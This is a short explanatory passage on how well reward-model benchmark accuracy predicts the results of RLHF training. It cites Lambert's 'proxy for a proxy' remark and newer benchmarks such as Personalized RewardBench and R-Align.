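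Lambert calls a reward model's benchmark accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because accuracy predicts the reward model's usefulness and the reward model predicts people's judgements. Accuracy remains the main measure because calculating it requires only labels, not the true reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that accuracy counts every error as harmful, although errors differ in how they affect training.

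Newer benchmarks are designed to predict training results better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports a considerably higher correlation with both best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer, and found that their accuracy alone was only weakly related to the quality of the trained chatbots. On one benchmark, HelpSteer3, a score that also took the reasons into account had a correlation of 0.947 with the chatbots' quality. A reward model that picks the right answer for the wrong reason may fail when training produces answers unlike those in the benchmark.
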